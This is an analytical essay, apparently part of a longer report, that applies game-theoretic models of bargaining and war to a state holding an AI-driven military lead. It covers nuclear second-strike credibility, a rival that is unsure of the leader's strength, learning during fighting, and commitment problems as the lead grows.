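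Winter-Levy describes a long dispute over whether near-certainty is necessary. Some scholars think that destroying 90 per cent of a rival's arsenal would be pointless, while planners see a great difference between losing two cities and losing twenty. They disagree about how damage grows with the number of weapons that arrive. American policy has long followed the planners.

Suppose 300 weapons would cost the leader ten times the stakes. If every weapon does equal damage, 30 surviving weapons would cost it the full value of the stakes, which is still too much for its threat of war to be credible. Five would cost it only 0.17 of the stakes, and with p at 0.99, a rival making the offers would then concede about 0.32. But if the first five weapons hit the largest cities and together cost the leader twice the stakes, the leader would have no credible threat. The second assumption seems more realistic,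 because a retaliating government would presumably aim its last few weapons where they would do the most damage.

Time matters as much as reliability. Winter-Levy thinks the critical question is whether AI gives the leader new advantages faster than the rival can adapt. The rival would see a huge network of sensors or interceptors years before it was ready, but might not notice that the leader had become better at analyzing intelligence it already collects. The rival could then be vulnerable for a time without knowing it.

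Such a secret would be more useful for attacking than for bargaining. The rival will not make concessions to avoid a danger it doesn't believe in, and evidence convincing enough to change its mind would probably help it fix the weakness. The rival might also strike first, even if its fears are mistaken.

*Superintelligence vs. The Second Strike*, a forum essay, argues that nuclear weapons give a state only temporary protection, because without a comparable AI base it can't improve its forces fast enough and will eventually lose its ability to retaliate. An essay published by the Modern War Institute at West Point argues that the contest would be more even, because AI would help states disguise and protect their forces as well as find an opponent's. It adds that any decisive lead might be short-lived and hard to recognise. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* argues that spies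 could also make the advantage temporary by stealing the technology behind it.

If the lead grows over several years, the sceptics have the better case. Their argument about countermeasures assumes only that the rival notices the danger and can afford to respond, and cheap responses are available. Their case is weaker if AI goes from ordinary to far beyond human ability within months. Lalwani acknowledges that this "could really change the calculus", although she and Winter-Levy expect armed forces and governments to adapt much more slowly than the technology. An estimate can reflect this by keeping the ceiling in its central case and separately working out what would follow if r fell below the limit.

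### Testing a claim that AI has removed the ceiling

Some writers on AI strategy assume that a large enough lead would overcome nuclear deterrence. Aschenbrenner, quoted in *The three main doctrines on the future of AI*, expects the advantage to be "decisive even against nuclear deterrents". Anyone who claims this should estimate the chance that retaliation would still arrive. The analyst can compare that estimate with (p − q − c₀)/D, where c₀ is the leader's cost of war without retaliation. With the values used above, a 90 per cent chance of disarming the rival is far too low. Giving only the share of weapons that the leader could destroy leaves out how many would survive and what they would hit.

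The chance that a disarming attack would fail is also hard to estimate. Showing with 95 per cent confidence that it fails less than 5 per cent of the time would take 59 successful rehearsals in a row under real conditions, and no state can hold even one. Simulations help, but they cannot show what the rival has hidden. Lalwani asks whether a president who heard that an AI system had located every Chinese nuclear weapon would simply believe it.

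Doubt about the system can matter more than the number it produces. Suppose the system puts the chance of retaliation at 1 per cent, but officials think there is a one in ten chance that it is badly wrong, in which case retaliation would arrive half the time. The overall chance is

0.9 × 0.01 + 0.1 × 0.5 = 0.059

or 5.9 per cent, and the leader's threat is not credible. Horowitz warns that people tend to trust a new technology too much at first and then, after disappointments, too little. Overconfidence could lead a government to make a threat that it ought not to carry out, while excessive doubt could leave a real capability without any effect on the terms.

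The last question is what the rival would do between noticing the danger and losing its ability to retaliate. In Rodriguez's published highlights from her interview with them, Winter-Levy and Lalwani say that many useful countermeasures, such as netting over roads and dummy launchers, need little technology. Anyone claiming that the leader could find and destroy the rival's current forces should therefore also estimate how many launchers and decoys the rival could add before the leader was ready, what each would cost, and how much the leader would have to spend to counter it.

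## Allowing for a rival who does not know how strong the leader is

The calculations so far have assumed that both governments know the leader's chance of winning a war. In practice, the rival has to judge an AI lead from outside. Its doubts can raise the leader's share, leave it unchanged or lead to war, depending on whether the leader shares those doubts, is confident of the opposite or knows more than the rival.

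### When neither government knows the odds

Suppose the leader has new targeting software that nobody has used in a war, and both governments think the leader's chance of winning is equally likely to be 0.5 or 0.9. The average is 0.7, so the bargaining range in the base example runs from 0.6 to 0.8, as it would if both knew the chance was 0.7. As long as war can only be won or lost, this shared doubt makes no difference even to governments that dislike risk, because it adds no new outcomes.

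Shared doubt matters more if a war could end in a division. Suppose war would give the leader a share of either 0.3 or 0.7, with equal chance, and each government's satisfaction rises with the square root of its share. Each then values war at the average of √0.3 and √0.7, or 0.69, the same as a guaranteed share of 0.48. Ignoring the costs of fighting, both would rather settle than fight if the leader's share were between 0.48 and 0.52. If the possible shares were 0.1 and 0.9, the average share would still be 0.5, but the range would widen to 0.40–0.60. An AI system that makes wars less predictable without improving the leader's average result therefore makes the leader's threat to fight less credible.

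An analyst's doubts affect an estimate differently from a rival's. The leverage averaged 0.11 over the error band for the odds, which is the correct figure if both governments know the odds and only the analyst doesn't. If the governments share the analyst's doubt, they will bargain from the average odds of 0.69, and the leverage is 0.09.

### When each government is too confident

Overconfidence can leave no deal that satisfies both sides, as it did in the earlier example of two equally strong states. If the leader puts its odds at 0.8 and the rival puts them at 0.5, the leader wants at least 0.7 and the rival will concede at most 0.6. Whatever the existing division is, at least one of them would rather fight than keep it. The general condition for an empty range is

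leader's estimate of p − rival's estimate of p > c_L + c_R

Slantchev shows why an untested technology makes disagreement more dangerous. Suppose both governments accept that the leader's chance of winning is 0.9 if its new system works and 0.6 if it fails, and disagree only about the probability that it works. Their estimates of that probability must differ by more than two thirds before no settlement is acceptable to both, because two thirds of the 0.3 gap is 0.2, the amount they would together lose by fighting. If the system would instead raise the leader's chance of winning from 0.5 to 1, a difference of just over 0.4 is enough. Such disagreements can come from military doctrine, when one side trusts its methods of attack and the other trusts its methods of defence.

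Fey and Ramsay, in *Mutual Optimism and War* (2007), doubt that each side's optimism could lead rational governments to fight knowingly. In their example, Alice and Bob each roll a die, look at their own number and decide whether to play. The higher number wins, but both have to agree to play, and playing costs each of them a little. Alice might think a 4 is good enough, since it beats half the numbers Bob could have. But if Bob also plays only with a 4 or better, her 4 can at best tie. So both should hold out for a 5, but then a 5 is too low for the same reason. Neither plays, even with a 6, because the only opponent who would accept also has a 6.

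Two governments preparing for war should reason in the same way. If the rival is willing to fight at odds that look hopeless to the leader, the leader should ask what the rival knows. Fey and Ramsay prove that this reasoning rules out war caused by mutual optimism if war requires both sides to stand firm, both can tell that it is coming, and both held the same beliefs before receiving any private information. The proof still works if governments ignore some unwelcome news, but it can fail if they started with different beliefs.

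Slantchev and Tarar, in *Mutual Optimism as a Rationalist Explanation of War* (2011), criticize the assumption that war occurs only if both sides stand firm. Suppose war is worth 0.25 to each state and the available settlement gives the first 0.8 and the second 0.2. The second state would rather fight, but in Fey and Ramsay's model the first can prevent war by choosing to negotiate, whereas real states can attack without the other's consent.

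Slantchev and Tarar also think the comparison with a wager is misleading. A gambler with a high number wants to hide it so that the other player will bet, whereas a strong state in a crisis wants to show its strength to win concessions without a war. Because a weak state wants to look just as strong, a government's readiness to fight reveals less about it than a gambler's readiness to bet does about him.

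Slantchev and Tarar have the better argument for estimating leverage, because a leader that threatens war can start one without the rival's consent. But Fey and Ramsay are right that each side should learn from the other's behaviour. Their 2019 paper, *Reasoning about War with Uncertainty about Victory*, drops the disputed assumption and lets either state attack. In its example, each state is equally likely to have a new offensive weapon, only a defence against it, or neither. A state with the weapon beats an undefended one 90 per cent of the time but a defended one only 30 per cent. All other wars are even, and peace gives each state half.

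A state that has only the defence would win 57 per cent of the time against an opponent picked at random, but it does not choose to fight, even if war would do little damage. An opponent with the weapon will attack whatever the defended state does, so the defended state's choice matters only when the opponent lacks the weapon, and then its odds are even. Two defended states can therefore stay at peace even though each expects that it would win a war. A state with the weapon, however, attacks an undefended one that rates its own chances at 37 per cent.

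In a second example, all the states are pessimistic but may still fight. Some have a hidden weakness, and the others would beat them 65 per cent of the time. If every state without the weakness is expected to attack, holding back is a sign of weakness, which gives the others a reason to attack. Peace is also possible with the same numbers if nobody expects an attack.

The peace terms in both examples are fixed, so a frightened state can't offer its opponent concessions to avoid a war. The examples therefore overstate how easily wars start. But they do show that an analyst should consider what each government would still believe after seeing that the other was prepared to fight, and not simply compare how confident the two sound.

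### When only the leader knows its strength

Suppose the leader knows its chance of winning a war but the rival does not. That chance is 0.6 if the leader is weak and 0.9 if it is strong. War is worth 0.5 to a weak leader, the same as what it already holds, and 0.8 to a strong one. The rival makes one offer, and the leader either accepts it or fights.

The rival can be sure of avoiding war by raising the leader's share to 0.8 and keeping 0.2 for itself. If it offers no change, it keeps 0.5 against a weak leader, but a strong leader attacks, and the war is worth nothing to the rival. If the rival thinks the leader is equally likely to be strong or weak, offering no change is worth 0.25 to it on average, which is more than 0.2. It therefore offers no change and faces an even chance of war.

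The rival keeps refusing until the probability reaches

(0.9 − 0.6) / (0.9 − 0.6 + c_L + c_R) = 0.3 / 0.5 = 0.6

which is the threshold that Slantchev and Tarar derive, with this example's numbers. A rival that is 59 per cent sure that the leader is strong still refuses, and then has a 59 per cent chance of war. If war would cost the rival 0.2 instead of 0.1, the threshold falls to 50 per cent, and if it would cost 1, to 21 per cent. A rival with more to lose concedes on weaker evidence.

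The rival's uncertainty can therefore help a weak leader a great deal. A weak leader would gain nothing if the rival knew the truth, but gains 0.3 once the rival thinks the leader is more than 60 per cent likely to be strong. A strong leader gets 0.8 whether the two sides settle or fight.

The jump at 60 per cent comes from allowing only two levels of strength. If the leader's chance of winning could be anything from 0.6 to 0.9, with every value equally likely, the rival's best offer is a share of 0.7. A leader whose chance is 0.8 or below accepts, and a stronger one fights, so the chance of war is one in three. The offer then rises gradually, rather than jumping, as war becomes more damaging to the rival. A leader with a 0.65 chance of winning gets a share 0.15 larger than it would if the rival knew how strong it was.

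One objection is that the rival should make a better offer after a refusal. In the two-strength example, a refusal shows that the leader is strong, and the rival would then rather concede 0.8 than fight. Fey and Ramsay (2007) argue that war happens in such models only because the rules forbid this last offer. But if a better offer always followed a refusal, a weak leader would also refuse the first one, and a refusal would no longer show that the leader is strong.

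Slantchev and Tarar show that if the rival can also block an attack by continuing to talk, it never concedes anything and the leader never gets to fight, a result they call "obviously substantively silly". They also show that when the leader could have any of three levels of strength, its refusal may leave the rival unsure how strong it is. In their numerical example, a rival that starts out 30 per cent sure that the leader is of the strongest kind becomes 47 per cent sure after one refusal. It would still hold back part of what the strongest leader demands, because it needs to be about 56 per cent sure before conceding everything.

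### Whether better negotiations could prevent the war

The rival's gamble depends on the rules of the negotiation, so a mediator or a longer exchange of offers might make war less likely. Fey and Ramsay, in *Uncertainty and Incentives in Crisis Bargaining* (2011), prove results that hold for every procedure in which each side remains free to fight. They use the revelation principle, a theorem from economics. Under this principle, a simpler procedure in which each side reports its private information and has no reason to lie could achieve whatever any other bargaining procedure achieves. Proving that no procedure can guarantee peace therefore requires checking only the simpler ones.

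Whether war can be ruled out depends on what the states are unsure about. If both know the odds of winning and are unsure only of each other's war costs, some procedure can always rule it out. For example, a mediator could propose giving the leader a share equal to p, its probability of winning. Both sides do better with this than with war, whatever their costs are, because war gives them the same division on average and imposes those costs as well.

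If the rival is unsure of the leader's odds of winning a war, it may be impossible to guarantee peace. A bargaining procedure that never leads to war has to give strong and weak leaders the same terms on average, since otherwise weak leaders would imitate strong ones. In the example, those terms have to give the leader at least 0.8 of what is at stake, or a strong leader would fight. The rival will accept them only if it thinks the leader's average odds are at least 0.7, which means it must see at least a one-in-three chance that the leader is strong. If it thinks the chance is lower, no procedure can rule out war, because the losses from war are too small to make both the rival and a strong leader prefer the same terms to fighting.

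| Rival's belief that the leader is strong | Result if the rival makes a single offer | Could another procedure rule out war? |
|---|---|---|
| Below 33% | No concession, and a strong leader fights | No |
| 33% to 60% | No concession, and a strong leader fights | Yes |
| Above 60% | Leader's share rises to 0.8 without war | Not needed |

In the middle row, a mediator who offered the leader 0.8 could keep the peace if the rival's only alternative was war. But the rival would rather make its own offer, because it does better on average by gambling that the leader is weak. Fey and Ramsay show that an outsider could still secure peace by adding to the settlement when the rival puts the chance that the leader is strong below one third. If the rival puts that chance at 20 per cent, the outsider has to add at least 0.04.

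These results limit how far an estimate can rely on hidden strength. When there is no risk of war, the terms can reflect only what the rival can see or infer. A leader can get better terms than a weaker leader in the same position only if a refusal might lead to fighting. The same is true of resolve. A government that cares more about a dispute gets better terms as a result only if it accepts some chance of war.

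### Why the leader may be unable to prove its strength

If the leader could show how strong it was, the rival would have no reason to gamble. But a weak leader gains 0.3 by passing for a strong one, so it will make the same claims, and the rival will discount them. To be convincing, evidence must be something a weak leader couldn't produce. Slantchev gives the example of military exercises, which poorly trained troops would perform badly.

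Other kinds of strength lose their value once the rival knows about them, as Japan's war plan would have in 1904. In 1950 the United States tried to find out whether China would fight if American forces entered North Korea. It looked for troop movements from the air, watched for war preparations in Beijing and asked allies with contacts in China. It found nothing, crossed into the North and met a Chinese army. China had secretly moved more than 300,000 soldiers, who marched only at night. In Slantchev's view, showing those troops would have persuaded the Americans to stay out. But China couldn't be sure of that, and the United States might have bombed the troops instead.

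A flaw in a computer network poses the same problem. Suppose a strong leader's AI has found several ways into the rival's air defences. If the leader reveals enough of them to convince the rival, the rival repairs those, and the leader's chance of winning falls from 0.9 to 0.85. A rival making the offers then concedes 0.75. The leader could have had 0.8 by fighting without revealing anything, so it keeps the secret.

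If the two sides would split the savings from avoiding war evenly, the leader would get 0.85 after revealing the flaws, and disclosure would be worthwhile. In general, a strong leader facing war gains from disclosure only if it lowers the leader's odds of winning by less than the leader's share of those savings. That share can't exceed 0.2 in the base example, so a leader whose strength depends heavily on surprise has little reason to reveal that strength.

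An advantage gives the leader more leverage if the leader can reveal it without losing it. A rival that learns how many interceptors the leader has built can respond, but it can't eliminate them by patching its software, as it could with a vulnerability the leader planned to exploit. Two AI leads that would be equally useful in a war can therefore differ greatly in how much they improve the leader's terms.

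### How hard it is to judge an AI lead

In *Will AI and Humanity Go to War?*, Goldstein lists reasons why AI capabilities are hard to estimate. He is writing about a possible war between humans and AI systems with their own goals, so only part of his argument applies to two states. For example, his points about weapons that work on people but not on machines do not apply.

Several features of AI make it hard for a rival to judge how strong the leader is. There is no obvious way to turn a score on a multiple-choice test into a chance of winning a war. Developers train AI systems instead of writing out the systems' plans, so even the developers have limited insight into how a system will pursue a goal. A system that behaves fairly predictably in tests may also do something surprising in a new setting.

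Goldstein acknowledges that none of this necessarily makes the two sides disagree, since victory may be equally hard for both to predict. He answers that humans and AI systems may analyse evidence in very different ways, that people may underestimate AI, and that bluffing could matter more when everyone starts out unsure. The first reply is weak for two governments, because their analysts can run the same tests on any model that both can use, but the point about bluffing applies well to them.

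The difficulty of measuring AI is therefore dangerous mainly when one side knows more than the other. If the leader's best model is public, the rival can test it, and both sides share much of the remaining doubt. If a company or government doesn't release its best model, the leader knows about an advantage that the rival can only guess at. It may be even harder for the rival to see how far the leader's armed forces have adopted AI. The rival has secrets too, such as which of its launchers are decoys and how well its networks would hold up under attack. Each government may then have good reasons for confidence that the other can't see.

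Unreliable tests can also make a leader less demanding. Suppose a leader's trials put its chance of winning at 0.9, but it thinks there is an even chance that the system will fail in a real war, which would lower that figure to 0.6. Its overall chance of winning is then 0.75, so it will settle for a 0.65 share of what is in dispute instead of 0.8. The rival will concede that much once it sees a 43 per cent chance that it faces such a leader, compared with 60 per cent in the earlier case. A leader that takes its doubts seriously is therefore less likely to end up in a war than one that trusts its test results and holds out for 0.8.

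The leader could prove some of its AI's skill without giving away its most valuable secrets. The rival could build a closed network, plant flaws in it and give the leader's system a few hours to break in. A leader without a capable system would probably fail, and passing the test would not require it to reveal what it knew about the rival's real networks. But the rival would learn something about the leader's methods, and the usual doubts about test networks would remain.

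### Putting the rival's doubts into an estimate

An estimate of peaceful leverage should use the rival's view of the leader's odds of winning, not the true odds. An analyst can list the parts of the lead that the rival can observe or reasonably infer, and calculate the odds, p, from those alone. Adding the hidden parts gives a second figure, which indicates what the leader would be prepared to fight for. If the two figures differ by less than the total cost of war, some deal remains possible. If they differ by more, the analyst should report a risk of war instead of a larger concession from the rival.

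If the rival suspects a hidden advantage but can't confirm it, the analyst also needs to estimate how likely the rival thinks it is. In the two-strength example, suppose the analyst thinks this belief is equally likely to be anywhere from 40 to 80 per cent. Half the time it is below 60 per cent and the rival offers nothing. The other half of the time the leader gains 0.3, so the average change in the agreed terms is 0.15. When the rival offers nothing, its belief averages 50 per cent. If that belief is accurate, the leader is strong in half of those cases and attacks, which makes the overall chance of war one in four. An estimate that reported only the average gain of 0.15 would omit this risk.

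## Updating the terms once fighting has begun

The calculations for a poorly informed rival treated war as a single gamble, but most wars end in a settlement while both armies can still fight. *The Principle of Convergence in Wartime Negotiations* (Slantchev 2003) therefore models fighting and bargaining as one process. Each government learns about its opponent's strength from every battle and refused offer. Their estimates move closer together, and they settle once they would learn too little from further fighting to justify it.

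The two sides can reach a deal without agreeing on who would win. In the earlier example of overconfidence, no deal satisfied both sides because the leader put its odds at 0.8, the rival put them at 0.5 and war would cost each of them 0.1. If defeats raise the rival's estimate of the leader's odds to 0.61, it will concede up to 0.71. The leader's minimum is 0.7, so a deal is possible even though the estimates still differ by 0.19. Only the costs of further fighting count, so if finishing the war would cost each side 0.05, the estimates would have to come within 0.1 of each other.

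### How many battles it takes to convince a rival

The rival in the earlier example raises the leader's share by 0.3 once it is more than 60 per cent sure that the leader is strong. Suppose it starts at 30 per cent, and that a strong leader wins each battle with probability 0.8 and a weak one with probability 0.5. By Bayes' rule, the rival's belief after one win for the leader is

0.3 × 0.8 / (0.3 × 0.8 + 0.7 × 0.5) = 0.41

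A second win raises it to 52 per cent and a third to 64 per cent, at which point the rival does better by conceding.

A strong leader seldom loses a battle, so one defeat cancels the evidence from almost two wins. A leader that loses once therefore needs five wins instead of three to convince its rival that it is strong. If the war goes on until the rival is convinced, a strong leader fights 7.5 battles on average. A weak leader wins its first three battles one time in eight, and the rival then concedes to it by mistake.

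This arithmetic leaves out how each side acts on its expectation that the other will learn. Suppose each battle reduces a weak leader's payoff by 0.01, and it plans to stop at its first defeat and return to its old half share. Fighting reduces its payoff by 0.0175 on average, while a one-in-eight chance of gaining 0.3 adds 0.0375. The short war is therefore worth starting, even though a war to the finish would bring it no more than it already has. Slantchev concludes more generally that a state can rationally start a war it expects to lose, provided its opponent overrates it.

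If battles did more damage, fewer weak leaders would attack, so an attack would itself be evidence that the leader is strong. Suppose every strong leader attacks but only half of the weak ones do. The rival's estimate of the probability that the leader is strong then rises from 30 to 46 per cent before anyone has won a battle, and two wins by the leader are enough to make the rival concede.

The example also leaves out the ground that changes hands. In Slantchev's model, two states fight over a row of military objectives, one battle at a time. They take turns making offers, and a state that loses every objective loses the whole of the disputed good. Slantchev (2006), in a correction to *The Principle of Convergence in Wartime Negotiations*, gives figures for a state that is unsure of its enemy's strength. When it holds five of ten objectives, its opening offer keeps 34 per cent of the good.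 With eight objectives it keeps 46 per cent, and with nine it keeps 85 per cent. A victory that leaves the enemy close to collapse therefore changes the terms far more than one in the middle of the war.

### Whether battles or refusals reveal more

In a version of the same example, the state starts out thinking there is a 60 per cent chance that its enemy is weak, a 36 per cent chance that it is moderately strong and a 4 per cent chance that it is very strong. A weak enemy would accept the state's first offer, so a refusal rules out weakness and raises the chance that the enemy is very strong to 10 per cent. Losing a battle then raises that chance to 27 per cent, while winning one lowers it to 2 per cent. Slantchev thinks governments learn more from their opponents' bargaining than from the battlefield, because neither battle result rules out either of the remaining possibilities.

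Slantchev's correction, which fixes a mistake in the proof of his main proposition, qualifies this. He kept his conclusions, but the revised analysis shows that patient enemies of different strengths will often make the same unacceptable demand, so the other side can't infer their strength from what they demand and has to look at which offers they refuse.

In other models of wartime bargaining, governments learn from different sources of evidence. Wagner, whose 2000 article began much of this work, stressed that fighting reveals things that offers can't. In Smith and Stam's model, governments start with conflicting beliefs and revise them only in response to battles, not each other's offers. Powell's *Bargaining and Learning While Fighting* (2004) treats war as a series of rounds in which either side may collapse. The less informed state makes increasingly generous offers, and weaker opponents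 accept earlier.

In Filson and Werner's 2002 model, armies have limited resources, so a battle uses up strength as well as revealing it. In *The Dynamics of Bargaining and War* (2007), they describe the settings they had analysed until then as simple, and Slantchev points out that their 2002 solution allows for only two battles.

| Model | What reveals strength | How long the war lasts | What happens to the terms |
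|---|---|---|---|
| Wagner | Mainly the fighting | Until estimates are close enough for a deal | They follow the revised estimates |
| Filson and Werner | Refused offers and battles | At most two battles in the case they solved | They depend on beliefs and on the forces each side has left |
| Slantchev | Refused offers, some counteroffers and battles | Longer when uncertainty is greater and governments are more patient | They tend to worsen for the less informed side, but also depend on the latest battle |
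| Powell | Refused offers and survival | Short if the sides can exchange offers quickly | They improve steadily for the better informed side |
| Smith and Stam | Battles only | Until battles have removed the disagreement | They follow the battlefield |

Powell's model cannot represent a rival that becomes more hopeful after a victory, because its odds of collapse are fixed and continued resistance can only suggest strength. Slantchev's version is better suited to a war with a moving front. An analyst using it should update the belief about the leader's strength separately from the military position, since a leader can win battles that prove its strength without bringing the rival closer to defeat.

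### Why some wars last for years

If fighting reveals strength, wars should usually be short. Wars between states often are. Powell reports that the 78 interstate wars fought between 1816 and 1985 lasted about fifteen months on average, and only 13 lasted three years or more. Civil wars fit this prediction much less well. Of the 123 that began between 1945 and 1999, 70 lasted at least five years and 39 at least ten. Powell cites Fearon's observation that after a few years both sides usually know each other's abilities and resolve quite accurately, yet they keep fighting.

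Fearon (2007) and Powell both conclude that many long wars come from commitment problems. Fearon's *Fighting rather than Bargaining* gives the example of the Allies, who demanded unconditional surrender from January 1943 largely because they did not believe any deal with Hitler would hold. More information would not have helped them to settle. Learning more about an opponent can even lead to war, as in Powell's account of Britain in 1939.

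Fearon also sees a weakness in this explanation. Most interstate wars and perhaps a third of civil wars end in negotiated settlements, and the two sides often seem to have learned something from the fighting that made a deal possible. If mutual distrust were the only obstacle, the war should continue until one side won or something from outside made a deal enforceable. Slantchev and Leventoğlu offer one possible answer, which is that the war destroys so much that a surprise attack is no longer worth making, so a settlement can hold.

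Historical studies support the idea that governments learn from fighting, but they do not show how much a battle changes a government's estimate of its odds. Fearon cites work by Hein Goemans on how the main combatants of the First World War revised their aims, or failed to, as they learned about relative strength. Slantchev cites Paul Pillar for wars in which the two sides' positions converged without a decisive battle. Governments rarely record their odds before and after a battle, so statistical studies must infer learning from when wars end. Exhaustion also makes governments settle after heavy fighting, so its effect is hard to distinguish from that of learning.

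In Fearon's own model, the sides may fight for months without making a serious offer because a rebel group that accepts a modest deal reveals that it is weak, and the government can then offer it less. Suppose fighting gives the group 0.2 of the country's revenue each year. A weak group survives a year of war with probability 0.8, a strong one always survives, and both value next year's revenue at 0.9 of this year's. To make up for worse terms later, a weak group would want 0.997 of the first year's revenue. But a strong group would take any offer above 0.2 and then go back to war, so no offer can separate the two. The government therefore fights until the group has survived long enough to seem strong, and then offers terms that either kind would accept.

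The same fear could keep a rival from accepting a modest limit on its AI training during a war, because accepting might lead to demands for a stricter one. This is an inference from Fearon's model, which is about governments and rebels.

Baliga and Sjöström (2023) show in *Long Wars* that private information can prolong a war even when deals are binding and one side, the proposer, can make offers as often as it likes. Suppose the proposer thinks there is a 70 per cent chance that its opponent is weak. The chance of collapsing within a year is about 39 per cent for a weak opponent and about 10 per cent for the proposer, while a strong opponent never collapses. Each side gets 30 per cent of the disputed good's yearly value while they fight, and both discount the future at 5 per cent a year. If the opponent is strong, their formula implies at least a 65 per cent chance that the war lasts a year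 and at least a 37 per cent chance that it lasts two.

The side making the offers waits before offering terms that a strong opponent would accept, because offering them early would give too much to an opponent that is probably weak. This is a good reply to the claim that private information can explain only brief wars, but it does little to explain the longest ones. With these numbers, an opponent that had survived for ten years would have less than a 2 per cent chance of being weak, so the side making the offers would have almost nothing left to learn.

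A state also learns little from battles about how much its opponent wants. *Slow to Learn* (Spaniel 2018) considers uncertainty about how far one side wishes to conquer the other, and finds that fighting and bargaining may never fully resolve it. Its example is the failed American attempt, between the September 2001 attacks and the invasion of Afghanistan, to reach a settlement that would have left the Taliban in power. A rival at war with an AI leader could likewise become certain of the leader's strength and still not know whether the leader wanted a small territorial concession, such as a reef, or a change of government.

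### What a clash would reveal about an AI lead

AI does not appear in these models, so applying them to an AI lead requires inference. A limited clash gives the rival good evidence about the systems it involved. If the leader's drones sink several ships, the rival learns about target recognition and guidance, but very little about whether the leader could find the rival's submarines or keep an army supplied. The leader may also have held back its best systems for a larger war, so a poor performance is weak evidence that it has nothing better.

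Repeated victories can mislead too. The earlier calculation treated battles as independent, but three successful attacks may all exploit the same flaw in the rival's radar software. If the first success made the others certain, the rival's belief should rise only to 41 per cent, as it would after one win, instead of to 64 per cent. The rival learns more from a battle it fights after repairing the flaw.

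A disclosed cyber operation is evidence of a leader's strength to the extent that a weak leader would have failed at it. Suppose a strong leader would succeed with probability 0.9 and a weak one with probability 0.05. A success raises the rival's belief that the leader is strong from 30 to 89 per cent. But the leader chooses what to disclose. If it could make twenty independent attempts and reveal only a success, even a weak leader would have at least one success to reveal 64 per cent of the time. The rival's belief should then rise only to about 40 per cent. An analyst should therefore ask how many attempts the leader could have made, and estimate each kind of leader's chance of success before knowing the result.

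Capability can also change during the war. Slantchev argues that innovation may lengthen a war, because a state that has grown stronger demands more, or shorten it, because a weaker opponent realizes it can no longer extract concessions. Software could make such changes unusually fast, since the state with the AI lead can update systems already in the field without waiting for new ships.

Suppose the leader wins only one of its first three battles, so the rival's belief that the leader is strong falls to 10 per cent. The leader then installs a new model that makes it strong. A rival that assumes strength never changes will concede only after six straight defeats. A rival that knows about the update and thinks it had an even chance of working will immediately raise its belief to 55 per cent and concede after one defeat.

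Early battles can also make a leader's advantage look more lasting than it is. A leader may win them because the rival has never faced its drones, then lose the advantage once the rival learns to jam them. If the rival conceded after those early defeats, the terms would reflect an advantage that was already disappearing. When either side can update its systems every few weeks, an estimate of the advantage should give recent battles much more weight than early ones. A government that weights battles this way will have less evidence to rely on at any moment, so its beliefs may take longer to settle even though the war keeps producing new information.

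## Allowing for a lead that is expected to grow

Suppose the leader's odds of winning a war are 0.7 this year, and both governments expect them to be 0.9 next year. If the odds were going to stay at 0.7, war would be worth 0.6 to the leader in the base example, and a rival making the offers would have to raise the leader's share from 0.5 to 0.6. But a leader that waits a year can get 0.8, so it would be foolish to fight now. The rival knows this and keeps the terms at 0.5 for the year. The leader therefore has less leverage this year than it would if its odds were going to stay at 0.7.

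Besides delaying the leader's gains, expected growth can create the commitment problem that leads to preventive war. The leader cannot bind itself to be generous later, so it has to make concessions to the rival now, and the concessions it can make now are limited.

### When no payment is large enough

To find the limit, suppose the disputed good, such as a fishing ground, yields benefits worth 1 every year. Each state values next year's benefits at 0.9 of this year's, so the whole stream of benefits, B, is worth 1/(1 − 0.9), or 10. The winner of a war gets all of B, and war lowers each state's payoff by 0.1 in every year from then on. With even odds, war now is worth (0.5 − 0.1) × 10 = 4 to each state.

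Next year the leader's odds will rise by Δ and stay there. War will then be worth (0.4 + Δ) × 10 to the leader, and it will accept nothing less. The most that peace can give the rival is all of this year's benefits, plus whatever the leader cannot claim later:

1 + 0.9 × [10 − (0.4 + Δ) × 10] = 6.4 − 9Δ

If this comes to less than 4, the rival does better by fighting now. That happens once Δ exceeds about 0.27.

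Powell derived the general condition. Write M_L and M_R for what each state could secure by fighting, and δ for the value of next year's benefits relative to this year's. War follows when

δM_L(next year) − M_L(now) > B − [M_L(now) + M_R(now)]

The left side is the growth in the leader's value for war over one period, and the right side is the surplus that the two states save by keeping the peace. In the notation used here, the condition becomes

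Δ > [c_L + c_R + (1 − δ)(p − c_L)] / δ

For very patient states, δ is close to 1, and war follows if the odds shift by more than c_L + c_R in one period. In the base example, this threshold is 0.2.

The table gives results for δ = 0.9, with each state starting from half and the rival making the offers after the shift. The last column averages the leader's gain over all years, giving early years more weight.

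| Expected rise in the leader's odds | Leader's share from next year | Least the rival must hold this year | Leader's average gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.10 | 0.50 | Nothing | 0 |
| 0.20 | 0.60 | 0.40 | 0.09 |
| 0.25 | 0.65 | 0.85 | 0.10 |
| Above 0.27 | None, because the rival fights | No offer is enough | −0.10 |

With a rise of 0.2, the leader concedes nothing extra this year, because the rival already holds more than 40 per cent. With a rise of 0.25, the leader must give the rival another 0.35 of the benefits for a year. An analyst who looked only at next year's odds would report a gain of 0.15, but the average gain is 0.10.

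The rival can always fight at today's odds, so it will reject any deal worth less to it than fighting now. The leader's average share over time therefore cannot exceed p + c_R, calculated with today's p, however strong the leader expects to become. This cap is probably the most useful result here for anyone making an estimate, because it can be calculated without forecasting the lead.

The limit of 0.27 is much less robust. If the leader could make final demands after the shift, it would take everything up to p + Δ + c_R, and the largest rise compatible with peace would fall to 0.07. If war cost each side 0.1 only once, instead of every year, the limit would be 0.08 even with the rival making the offers. The condition also depends on changes in war costs, because a drop in the leader's own costs from 0.35 to 0.1 raises its value for war as much as a rise of 0.25 in its chance of winning.

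### How speed and patience change the limit

The period in this calculation runs from the rival's last chance to fight at the old odds until the new odds arrive. If the shift takes a month instead of a year, the leader has only a month's benefits to offer the rival. States that discount the future by 10 per cent a year discount it by less than 1 per cent a month, so the limit falls from 0.27 to about 0.21. The limit also falls if the rival is more patient, because it then cares more about the bad years ahead and less about one good year now. With less patience, at a δ of 0.8 per period, the limit is 0.35.

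In the volume by Kreps and colleagues, two contributors disagree about whether a fast AI race is more dangerous. Sarah Kreps argues that the main danger is a long period in which nobody knows how close a rival is to very powerful AI, so a faster and more open race might be safer. Miles Brundage expects speed to make companies and governments cut corners, and warns that a state may strike first if it thinks a rival is about to neutralise its deterrent. The arithmetic supports Brundage insofar as speed leaves less time for payment, but it does not settle Kreps's point about uncertainty.

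Slow growth is not always safe either. The political scientist Colin Krainin has studied slow but persistent shifts. Suppose the leader's odds will rise from 0.5 to 0.7 next year and to 0.9 the year after. Each rise is small enough for peace if no other follows. But a leader that expects a second rise will not settle for the terms that odds of 0.7 would bring. Even if the rival got all the benefits for two years and 0.2 of them afterwards, peace would be worth 3.52 to it, less than the 4 it could get by fighting at once.

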